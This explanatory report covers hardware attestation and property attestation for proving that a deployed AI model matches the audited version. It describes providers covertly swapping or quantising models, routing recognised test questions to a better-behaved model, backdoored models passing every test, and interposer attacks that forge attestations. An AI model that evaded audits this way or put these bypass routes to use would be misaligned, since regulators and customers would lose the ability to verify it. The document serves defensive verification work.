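# Hardware attestation for AI systems: proving privately that a model's properties have not changed

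## The problem of showing that an AI system has not changed

Hardware attestation is a computer security technique in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check the statement without touching the machine. The chip carries a secret key for which its manufacturer has issued a certificate, so anyone who trusts the manufacturer can tell a genuine statement from a forgery. Researchers and some AI companies now want developers to be able to use the technique to prove to an outsider that the AI model in service is the one that passed a test, without revealing the model.

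In a simplified example, an auditor tests a language model in January and reports that it refuses to help with weapons. The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The developer adds code that runs the weights, a filter that screens questions and answers, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first words. In June, a hospital about to buy the service, or a regulator about to rely on the January report, needs to know whether the developer is still serving the same model with the same safeguards. Regulators tend to assess a model once and then assume that both stay the same, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The developer, who claims that nothing has changed, is called the prover, and the hospital or regulator that checks the claim is called the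 verifier.

### Why the usual assurances leave doubt

The developer can say that nothing has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how far an outsider could check such a statement at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven of the nine published quantitative safety results, and all nine gave their models dated or versioned names. But none offered a way to trace an answer from its API (the interface through which customers' programs send questions to the model) back to the version described in the safety report. Each answer comes with a model name, but customers have only the provider's word that it is accurate. A name can also stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The study used only public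 documents and ordinary API access, so it covers what the companies disclose, and they may keep much better records internally.

An honest developer can also be wrong. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three of the company's own changes: a lower default for how hard the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that asked for shorter answers. The company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, but a broader set later showed that the added line had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Fortune (2026) quoted a user who appreciated the explanation but still withheld trust. Insiders can make changes too. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in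 which X users got a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees.

A contract can penalize a breach, but only if someone discovers it, and the contract may itself restrict the testing that would reveal it. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses against competing products that are broad enough to cover it. In the market for resold access, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. An audit of three found evidence, at some endpoints, consistent with false claims about which model was answering.

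The verifier could instead question the service in January and again in June, and compare the answers. Chauvin and colleagues send a prompt of one letter, "x", and record the probabilities that the API reports for the first token (a word or a piece of one) of the reply. A shift in the average probabilities can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. They watched 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, return these probabilities, so the method cannot be used on the rest. A shift may also come from new hardware or serving software as easily as from a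 new model.

The task is harder when the tester sees only the model's text output. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's output from that of its quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The paper also describes how a dishonest provider could hide a switch, for instance by sending only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine one.

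*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a newer test for detecting a provider that diverts a fraction of its traffic to another model. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, and counts the answers that stand out. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 US cents in total, the test had a median chance of 99% of catching a provider that diverts a tenth of its traffic. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, which is the kind of change the verifier in June has to worry about, the chance was 33%, 42%, 69% or zero, depending on who served the old release and with what settings. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a stronger result with a different signal, the model's choices among software tools, which distinguished the versions in all 630 pairs tested.

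Even a perfect record of a model's answers to test questions cannot prove that the model has not changed. Different answers show that something changed, but matching answers show only that these questions did not expose a change. A model with a backdoor, meaning altered behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger, could answer every question as it did before the backdoor was added.

Even if the developer gave the verifier the January model's weights, the verifier would still have to find out whether the June server runs that model. *API-TAIL* already assumes this access, since its test needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. But the developer would refuse to share them, because weights are expensive to produce and anyone with a copy can use the model. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* calls for protecting frontier models far beyond standard commercial practice, and Anthropic's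 *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) classes the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

### Hashes, signatures and isolated processors

The alternative is to let the verifier check the model's hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. For example, the common function SHA-256 gives a file containing only the word "hello" a 64-character hash beginning 2cf24dba5fb0a30e. Capitalising the first letter, which flips a single bit in the usual encoding, gives a hash beginning 185f8db32271fe25. Likewise, if one number changes in a file of a trillion weights, the hash no longer matches the original. For files of that size, Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on attested hardware, uses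 a tree of hashes. It hashes the file block by block, then hashes the hashes, and repeats this until it has a single root hash, which it publishes.

A published hash of this sort is a commitment. It fixes the data now and allows a check later without revealing the data in the meantime. The data stay secret only if they are hard to guess, a condition that *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) states. Nobody will guess a trillion weights, but if a settings file reads either "filter on" or "filter off", the verifier can hash both versions and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to append a long random number to the file before hashing it, and to keep that number secret too.

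A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Only the private key can produce the signature, anyone can check it with the public key, and any change to the message makes the check fail. The signature shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. If a developer signs "this answer came from the January model" while serving another model, the signature is still valid.

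A genuine signed report can also be out of date. A server could keep one from January, switch models in February, and send the old report to everyone who asks. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each request and accepts only a report that contains it. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) uses unique challenges for this purpose.

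The remaining weak point is the party who computes the hash. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies every deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. They consider this the strongest link between a model's name and its file in their sample. But if Replicate's software reports the hash, a verifier must still trust Replicate about which file is running.

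A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that outside software, including the machine owner's, cannot read or alter. The hardware hashes the code it loads there to produce a measurement, then signs the measurement with its own key to produce an attestation. Recent Intel and AMD processors can isolate an entire virtual computer this way, as a confidential virtual machine, which can include Nvidia's H100 AI chip. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z explains that TEEs suit situations with several parties who distrust one another: the software's developer, the company whose machines it runs on, and the user. They must all trust the chip's manufacturer instead, because the chain of keys behind every signature leads back to it.

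### What a hash can show about a model

A verifier may care about what the system is, how its developer made it, or how it behaves. A hash is much more useful for checking some of these than others.

Hashing works best for checking what the system consists of: the weights, the code and the settings. A matching hash shows that the hashed files are the same, but it shows that the system is the same only if the hash covers every file that matters. In the Claude Code episode, according to Anthropic, the faults were in the product built around the model, so a hash of the weights alone would have matched throughout March and April while users were getting worse results. Abraham and Bucknall separate changes to the model from changes to the system around it (prompts, filters, the routing of requests) and from differences between the chatbot and the API, and they note that current rules mostly address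 the model. A mismatch also doesn't show how large a change is, so correcting a typing error in a comment looks the same as removing the safety filter.

A verifier can independently compute the expected hash, or reference value, of public software, but must get the hash of a proprietary model from the developer because the file is secret. The verifier then learns only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", and not whether the model has a backdoor.

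Claims about how a developer made a model cover the training data, the amount of computation and the training method. A hash can fix part of this record. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) examines commitments to training data that let a developer prove afterwards that a particular item was, or was not, in the set. This could matter to a publisher whose licence forbids training on its books. But hashes of the data and the weights do not show that this data produced those weights, or that the developer used no other data. Something trustworthy has to observe the training itself to establish both points.

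A system's hash, a string of 64 characters, does not reveal how the system behaves, but an auditor can record test results alongside it. For example, an auditor might record in January that the system with a particular hash refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. If the hash still matches in June, the January result still applies, provided that the hash covers everything the auditor tested and the system's use has not changed in a way that makes the test irrelevant. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful only when someone ties it to "something real like an audit". If the hash has changed by June, the January result no longer applies automatically, though the new system may be safer than the old one.

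### Two things to keep secret

Discussions of privacy in this field mix two separate demands. The developer wants to hide the model from the verifier, and the auditor often wants to hide the tests from the developer. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them or, as Cai and colleagues describe, route recognised questions to a better-behaved model. Some tests are also sensitive in themselves, since questions about weapons can contain classified information. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed auditing methods in which neither side reveals its secret to the other, at a workshop of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026.

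The demands are hard to satisfy together because a test needs the model and the questions in the same place. The developer has to hand over the model if the auditor runs the test. If the developer runs it instead, the auditor has to hand over the questions and trust the reported score. A published hash protects the model well enough, but it doesn't protect the questions.

### Where the idea comes from

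Remote attestation was developed for ordinary computers. Before a company lets a laptop onto its network, it might want evidence that the machine has started with the expected operating system. The machine reports signed hashes of its software, and the company compares them with a list of expected values. This works, but it reveals the machine's whole configuration, and every update changes the hashes.

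In 2004 two groups, J. Poritz and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory and A. Sadeghi and C. Stüble, proposed attesting properties instead of exact configurations. A protocol followed in 2006, according to the references in *Tree-formed Verification Data for Trusted Platforms* (2010). Sfyrakis and Groß's *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) explains that the scheme maps configurations to properties so that the machine need not disclose its configuration. In one common form, a trusted authority lists the hashes of configurations that have the property, and the verifier accepts any machine whose signed hash is on the list. Sadeghi and Stüble also pointed out that a program's hash identifies the program but guarantees nothing about what it does, a point Imamura takes up for proprietary software two decades later.

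The word "property" has since taken on a broader meaning in machine learning. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a meaningful relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. By this definition, "this model scored 70 on this test" and "this training run on this dataset produced this model" are both properties.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists as unsolved the problem of verifying that the deployed version of an AI system is the one that was audited. The paper sketches a two-stage solution. First, the developer loads the whole system, including its filters, into a cluster of trusted execution environments (TEEs). The auditor examines it there, and the cluster issues a certificate of what the auditor examined, which goes into a public registry. Later, a user requests a certificate with each answer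 and compares it with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed anything, the two do not match. Reuel and colleagues also note that developers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them, that running everything inside TEEs requires extra computing power, and that an auditor with access might try to steal the weights.

Two years later the workshop report singled out proof of which model version is running as both technically tractable and commercially useful. Developers also have their own reason to want such proof, because it would reveal tampering by insiders. In October 2026 an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* announced a prototype, running on the company's production systems, that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has so far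 caught one rare and harmless glitch. The stated aim is to assure the integrity of Anthropic's own token stream, but the hospital and the regulator need evidence that holds up even if they do not trust the company that produces it.

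## How a chip signs a statement about the software it runs

Evidence that does not depend on trusting the developer has to start from something the developer cannot copy or change. In hardware attestation, this is the secret key inside the processor. A chain of signatures connects that key to the report the hospital receives.

### From a key in the silicon to a signed quote

The manufacturer gives each processor a different secret and stores it in fuses, microscopic links that the factory can set only once. Software on the machine cannot read the secret, but circuits inside the chip use it to derive signing keys. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine processor. Gloria Z points out that without the certificate, a verifier would learn only that some key had signed the hash. The fused secret, the circuits that handle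 it and the manufacturer's signing key make up the root of trust. Every later check assumes that all three are trustworthy.

The processor also needs a record of what the machine has loaded. A computer starts in stages. Code built into the chip loads the firmware, which prepares the memory and the attached devices. The firmware loads a small program called the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register, a small protected store. No program can write a value of its choice there. It can only extend the register, which joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the pair, and keeps the result:

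new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Changing a single bit of the firmware changes every later value in the register. A malicious kernel cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded, because the bootloader records the kernel's hash before the kernel runs, and no practical calculation would return the register to the value the verifier expects.

A record of the whole server would still leave the verifier with too much to trust. Cloud servers run a hypervisor, a program that divides one machine into several virtual ones and can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) remove the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The hypervisor still starts the confidential virtual machine and gives it processor time, but the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the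 hypervisor never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) bases its tests on this property. As the hypervisor copies the first programs into protected memory, an Intel-signed component called the TDX module measures them. Four further registers can record what the virtual machine loads afterwards, such as its kernel and settings.

When the hospital asks for proof, software inside the virtual machine requests a report from the processor. The report lists the measurements, the versions of the firmware and the TDX module, and whether debugging is on. It also includes a 64-byte field where the requesting software puts the hospital's nonce. Only the same processor can check the report, because the report's authentication code depends on a key inside that processor. A separate Intel-signed program, the quoting enclave, checks the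 authentication code and signs the report with an attestation key, producing a quote that anyone can check. Another Intel-signed program certifies the attestation key with a key unique to that processor, and Intel certifies the processor's key. The chain runs from Intel's root key to the processor's key, then to the attestation key, and then to the quote.

The hospital's software already holds Intel's root certificate, so it can check each signature in the chain and make sure that Intel has not withdrawn any of the certificates. It checks that the quote contains its own nonce, which rules out a quote saved from January. It compares the firmware version with Intel's published list of known flaws, where a fully patched machine has the status "UpToDate". It rejects any machine in debug mode, since debugging would let the operator look inside. It then compares the measurements with the reference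 values recorded at the January audit. This comparison is useful only if the measurements cover every file that affects the model's behaviour.

The hospital also needs to know that it is talking to the attested machine and not to another server that has forwarded the quote. The virtual machine therefore creates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key into the 64 bytes together with the nonce. The hospital encrypts its questions with that public key, so a server that only forwarded the quote cannot read them.

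### Extending the chain to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs or similar accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once, and a quote about the main processor does not cover them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes two ways to include them. Some accelerators have their own isolation, encryption and signing keys. The designer has to attach accelerators without these features to the protected virtual machine, and data then travel to them unencrypted.

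Nvidia's data centre GPUs have had native support for attestation since the H100. Each GPU has its own key fused into the chip, and its certificates lead to Nvidia instead of Intel. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory, turns off profiling tools that might leak data, and then sets up an encrypted session with the confidential virtual machine. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the sender places encrypted data in a shared buffer, and the receiver copies and decrypts it. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes its checks. The hospital can ask for both the TDX quote and the GPU's report. The report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and security mode but not the model's weights, so evidence about the weights has to come from the measured software on the Intel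 side.

Data inside the GPU are not encrypted. Access controls protect the GPU's memory instead, according to Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which draws on the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The memory is also in the same package as the GPU, which makes it harder to tap than the removable memory modules beside a server's main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) listed memory encryption as a feature of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but no cloud provider then offered a B100, an early Blackwell chip, in confidential mode for testing.

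Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Most of the slowdown comes from traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, where each crossing adds a fixed delay. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, software that sent the GPU about 181 separate commands per step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. When the software recorded the commands and sent them as one batch, the ratio fell to 1.04.

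This sensitivity to software helps explain why published figures for performance loss differ so much. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 1–3% for well-configured services and 30–40% for common software with its standard settings. Yin and Wang found losses of 13–27%, and in one test they recovered 57% of the loss by changing one scheduling option. Both pairs work for companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's main B300 figures come from single runs. Even so, the results suggest that the slowdown is no longer a strong reason for a developer to refuse attestation when serving a model. The loss is greater in training, at 10–13% on eight GPUs, because the GPUs exchange much more encrypted data.

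### Releasing the key to the weights

The developer needs attestation as much as the hospital does if it runs its model on someone else's servers. Before the weights arrive, the developer wants proof that the cloud company cannot read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose storing the weights only in encrypted form and keeping the decryption key on a separate key server, which releases the key in four steps:

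1. A small program called a loader starts inside the TEE and fetches the encrypted weights.
2. The loader opens a secure connection to the key server.
3. It sends a signed attestation that contains a fresh public key.
4. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and sends it back.

Only the loader has the matching private key, so the cloud company cannot decrypt anything it holds, even though it carries all the messages and stores the weights.

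The protection depends on who controls the key server. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient option, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change the access rules and decrypt the weights, and so could the cloud company. Running the server on the developer's machines removes this risk, but the developer must then build it securely and check attestations correctly, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to create and keep the key inside the TEE. A RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this for models that need its two highest security levels, although some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key. Wherever the key server runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the developer to log each time it is used to decrypt the weights. For the riskiest models, they also suggest keeping the server offline except when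 the loader needs it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a version for accelerators that lack full support for confidential computing. Most of the serving software, which changes often, stays outside the protected area. Only a small loader in a separate virtual machine handles decrypted weights, and it accepts only programs reviewed by several engineers and signed by the company's build system. The root of trust is a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records the measured boot. Because accelerator support is incomplete, Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The trusted computing base is therefore larger than it would be with TDX and a confidential GPU.

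Both designs protect the weights, but neither automatically shows the hospital which weights are running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want a single loader program, with a single hash, to be able to load many different models. The January model and its replacement would then produce identical measurements. To distinguish them, the loader has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to a register or to the signed report. Anthropic also mentions letting outside parties validate the trusted code and run independent key servers. An auditor with such a server could release keys only to the loader it had examined.

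### What is available in late 2026

Nvidia's confidential mode works on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Gloria Z notes that Google and Apple both describe secure enclaves on accelerators in their private AI services, including Google's own TPUs. Support elsewhere is less consistent, and Anthropic urges hardware designers whose chips don't yet have confidential computing to consider adding it.

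The old limits on using several GPUs together have largely gone. The H100 did not encrypt data sent over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so *Confidential LLM Inference* concluded that the GPUs would have to communicate through the host. Nvidia's alternative was to assign a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid ran confidential workloads on eight B200 GPUs, and Yin and Wang describe B300 servers that a cloud company can divide into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang confirmed that encrypted traffic was fast within a group of two, but a software bug stopped them from running workloads on all eight.

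The largest model in Asad and Grunseid's tests had 397 billion parameters, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with two trillion parameters would fit at four bits per parameter, where it needs about 1,000 gigabytes and leaves space for users' conversations, but not at eight bits, where it needs about 2,000. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one protected domain, which should be large enough for such a model.

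Amazon's cloud made Vera Rubin NVL72 systems generally available on December 1, 2026 (Buck, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, 2026), and Google Cloud planned a European launch for November (ServerNews, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, 2026). Customers who rent the hardware may still not get access to its confidential mode. In September 2025, long after the H100's release, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered the chip in that mode for production use.

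Attesting many chips as one system is still difficult. On a B300 server, the cloud company's software decides which GPUs can exchange data over the shared switches. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check each GPU's report and the health of the connections, but can't check that software or the routes it has set. In a talk abstract, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) write that open problems include inconsistent implementations, gaps in standards, and binding separate components into one trusted system. Training frontier models also involves traffic between many machines, which neither benchmark measured.

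Some services already let customers check attestations. Gloria Z describes systems in production at Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil. In each, software on the user's device checks the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. Their main purpose is to prove that the company cannot read the user's data. Companies also use the technology to protect proprietary models that run in customers' own data centres. Nvidia reports that Dell and SpaceXAI do this on Blackwell GPUs.

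The big developers' ordinary interfaces have been slower to change, and none of those that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets a customer trace an answer to a tested version of the model. When Anthropic published its confidential inference design, it said it was too soon to predict which features might follow. The hospital's main obstacle may therefore be that nobody sells the attestation it needs, even though suitable hardware exists.

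### Where the chain breaks

The hospital never sees the chip, so it cannot tell a quote from a genuine processor from one forged on a laptop with a stolen key. The thief can put any measurement in the forged quote, including the hash of the audited January model, and add today's nonce. If the hospital accepts any genuine Intel processor, a key leaked from a single machine anywhere in the world is enough to deceive it. The thief can also send a forged quote to the developer's key server, which would then release the key that decrypts the weights.

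In 2025 two groups of academic researchers published three attacks showing that people with little money can extract such keys and other secrets. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between a server's main processor and its memory modules. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) assembled it from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

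The targets include SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, and SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. SGX still matters for TDX because the programs that sign TDX quotes run inside it.

| Attack | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope |
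| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Under €50 | Intel considers it out of scope, but says an integrity mode on newer chips can help |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | A fully updated Intel machine's certification key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |

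The cost figure for WireTap is from Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data*, and the figure for Battering RAM is from KU Leuven, one of the universities behind that attack. Intel (2025) replied to both attacks that it had never promised its memory encryption would fully protect against someone with physical access, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

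TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies attestation keys, so they could create their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked without a protected environment. The machine's status was UpToDate, so a careful verifier would have had no reason to reject it. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads without protection while passing the checks. Nvidia's signature was valid, but because the Intel attestation could be forged, nothing reliable tied the signature to the right machine.

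TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always gives the same encrypted result. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Chuang and colleagues note that it could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports a terabyte. Intel told them that it cannot correct the design with an update to existing chips, so a fix will require new hardware.

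*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, without physical access. AMD derives each chip's signing key from that chip's secret and its firmware version. Anyone who has the secret can therefore calculate the key for a patched version too, so the verifier can no longer rely on its check of the firmware version.

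Attackers can also learn secrets indirectly through side channels, such as timing, power use or the behaviour of shared components. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploited the way processors run instructions in advance, and Plundervolt, which used a voltage control to cause errors that leaked keys. Vendors could patch these flaws, but after each patch some machines still run the old version for a while, and a verifier who doesn't keep up with the vendor's notices will accept them. The developer's own software has the same problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the developer withdraws a faulty loader but forgets to remove it from the key server's list, an attacker can start the old loader, exploit its flaw and obtain the key to the weights.

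The chain can also fail with no attack on any customer's machine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia control the root keys for their products, and anyone who can use a root key can certify a false processor and produce valid attestations without owning a chip. A dishonest employee might do this, or a government might order it. Most companies already depend on these vendors for everything else they run, so they may accept the risk. A state checking a rival's data centres has more reason to object, especially if the vendor is based in the rival's country.

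### Replies and their limits

The simplest response to a leaked key is for the manufacturer to revoke its certificate, so that verifiers stop accepting quotes that depend on it. This works only if someone discovers the leak, and a developer who has extracted a key from its own server has a strong reason to hide it. Revocation is also poorly suited to design flaws. Chuang and colleagues say that their results affect nearly all server TEEs on the market. Revoking every vulnerable processor would end most confidential computing, while revoking only the keys known to have leaked would leave the other processors open to the same attack.

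A verifier can instead accept only machines in guarded buildings. An attacker needs physical access to a server to use an interposer, and *TEE Anchor* argues that the large cloud companies' data centres are therefore better protected. Ordinary attestation cannot show who runs a machine, so the verifier needs additional evidence. Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) seeks assurance that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter policy in which the verifier keeps a list of individual processors in secure locations and rejects all others, which makes a key stolen from a chip elsewhere useless.

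Attestation helps only when the party with physical control of the chip is not the party being checked. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Physical attacks partly undo this separation, because the company that runs the chip can open the server. This may be acceptable for a hospital using a developer's model on a large cloud, since the cloud company has little to gain from helping the developer cheat. But a developer that owns its data centre controls the chips meant to check it, as does a state that runs its own chips and might have signed a treaty in bad faith. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Closing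 this gap would take outside inspectors or enclosures that the operator cannot open unnoticed.

Requiring attestation from several manufacturers makes a claim harder to forge but the model's weights easier to steal. A verifier could require the same work to run on machines from two manufacturers and accept the result only if both machines attest to it and their results agree. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each system. Forging the claim requires breaking both, which has a 1% chance. But each machine needs the decrypted weights to do the work, so the attacker can steal them by breaking either one, which has a 19% chance. Adding a third manufacturer would cut the chance of forgery to 0.1% and raise the chance of theft to 27%. A regulator that mainly wants to prevent false claims might accept that tradeoff, but a developer that mainly fears theft would not.

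The benefit is probably smaller, because the chances are not independent. TEE.fail, for example, worked against both Intel and AMD. A server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU does not provide this kind of double check, because each company attests to a different part of the machine, and a false attestation from either can undermine the claim about the whole.

Open designs make the vendor's work easier to inspect. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for a root of trust, the circuitry that holds the keys and handles the measurements. Experts from rival states could check the same design for flaws or backdoors. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But a published design does not show that the factory built the chip to match it. It also does not fix the weaknesses in the encryption of a server's main memory that TEE.fail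 and Battering RAM exploited.

An open design also doesn't show who made the keys. Gloria Z points to physically unclonable functions as a way to avoid having the manufacturer generate and install them. These circuits derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. Somebody would still have to record which public keys belong to genuine chips, and the verifier would have to trust that record.

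## From signed hashes to signed properties of a model

Even if every signature in the chain is valid, the hospital learns only which files the server has loaded. It also wants to know how the model scored in the January audit, which data the developer trained it on, and whether that model produced the answer on a doctor's screen. A property attestation is a signed statement that answers such a question without revealing the model.

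### Signing an operation with its inputs and outputs

A property attestation covers an operation (such as training a model, testing it or answering a question), its inputs and its outputs. A program inside the TEE, called the measurer, hashes the inputs as it reads them, carries out the operation and hashes the outputs. It then puts the hashes into the 64-byte field of the hardware report, which held the nonce and the key when the hospital connected to the server. The field has room for only two SHA-256 hashes, so if there are more, the measurer hashes the whole list and puts the result in the field instead. The processor then signs the report as usual.

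The signed report contains the measurer's hash and the values the measurer put in the field. If the measurer's code writes those values only after doing the computation, a valid signature shows that the computation took place. The verifier therefore needs to know what the code does. The developer can publish the code for the verifier to read, because it contains no weights. The model's hash is now a separate item, so the same measurer can handle many models and the verifier can still tell them apart.

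Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of attestation for machine learning, to let a developer prove facts about training data, such as how well it reflects the diversity of a population. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built the first hardware-based version in *LAMINATOR*. They wanted to give readers reason to trust model cards, the short documents in which a developer describes a model's training and test results, usually without proof. Laminator runs each operation inside Intel SGX and produces signed entries for the card, covering a dataset's make-up, the training run, the model's accuracy and individual predictions.

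Laminator added at most 0.35% to the time of training runs and accuracy tests, but it slowed single predictions much more. The hardware signature took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while the smallest model made a prediction in less than one millisecond, so attestation made that model's predictions take about forty times as long. Laminator reduced this overhead by creating a signing key inside the TEE, attesting it once, and then signing each prediction with it in software. Based on the times Duddu and colleagues measured, this still added between 17% and 117% to prediction time. (Their table prints the ratios, 0.17 to 1.17, as percentages.) For the image classifiers, nearly all the remaining overhead came from rehashing the whole model for every prediction.

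The largest of these classifiers had 14.7 million parameters, and everything ran on the CPU. A language model needs a GPU, and its training data may not fit in protected memory.

### What PAL\*M signs

PAL\*M, by some of the same researchers, extends the method to language models. Its measurer runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel TDX server with an Nvidia H100, and the signed evidence includes the GPU's own attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues define what the measurer signs for each operation, from cleaning a dataset to holding a conversation.

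In the formulas below, M is a model, K is its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), T is the list of settings for the run, and D is a dataset. The function h is an ordinary hash, and H is a hash for datasets. Square brackets mark items that only some runs include.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset. PAL\*M treats fine-tuning and quantisation as two cases of one operation, which turns a model M into a new model M′:

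M′ = Opt(M, K, T, [A, D])

Signed: h(M′), h(M), h(K), h(T), h(id), [GPU attestation, h(A), H(D)]

The label id selects the procedure, Opt, from a fixed list. A is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that some methods train while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The statement means that running Opt on the model with hash h(M) under these settings produced the model with hash h(M′).

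For an evaluation, D is a test and s is the score:

s = Eval(M, K, D)

Signed: h(M), h(K), H(D), h(s), [GPU attestation]

The developer sends the score alongside the signed evidence, and the verifier hashes it to check that it matches h(s).

For a single answer, q is the question and r is the response:

r = M(K(q))

Signed: h(q), h(M), h(K), h(r), [GPU attestation]

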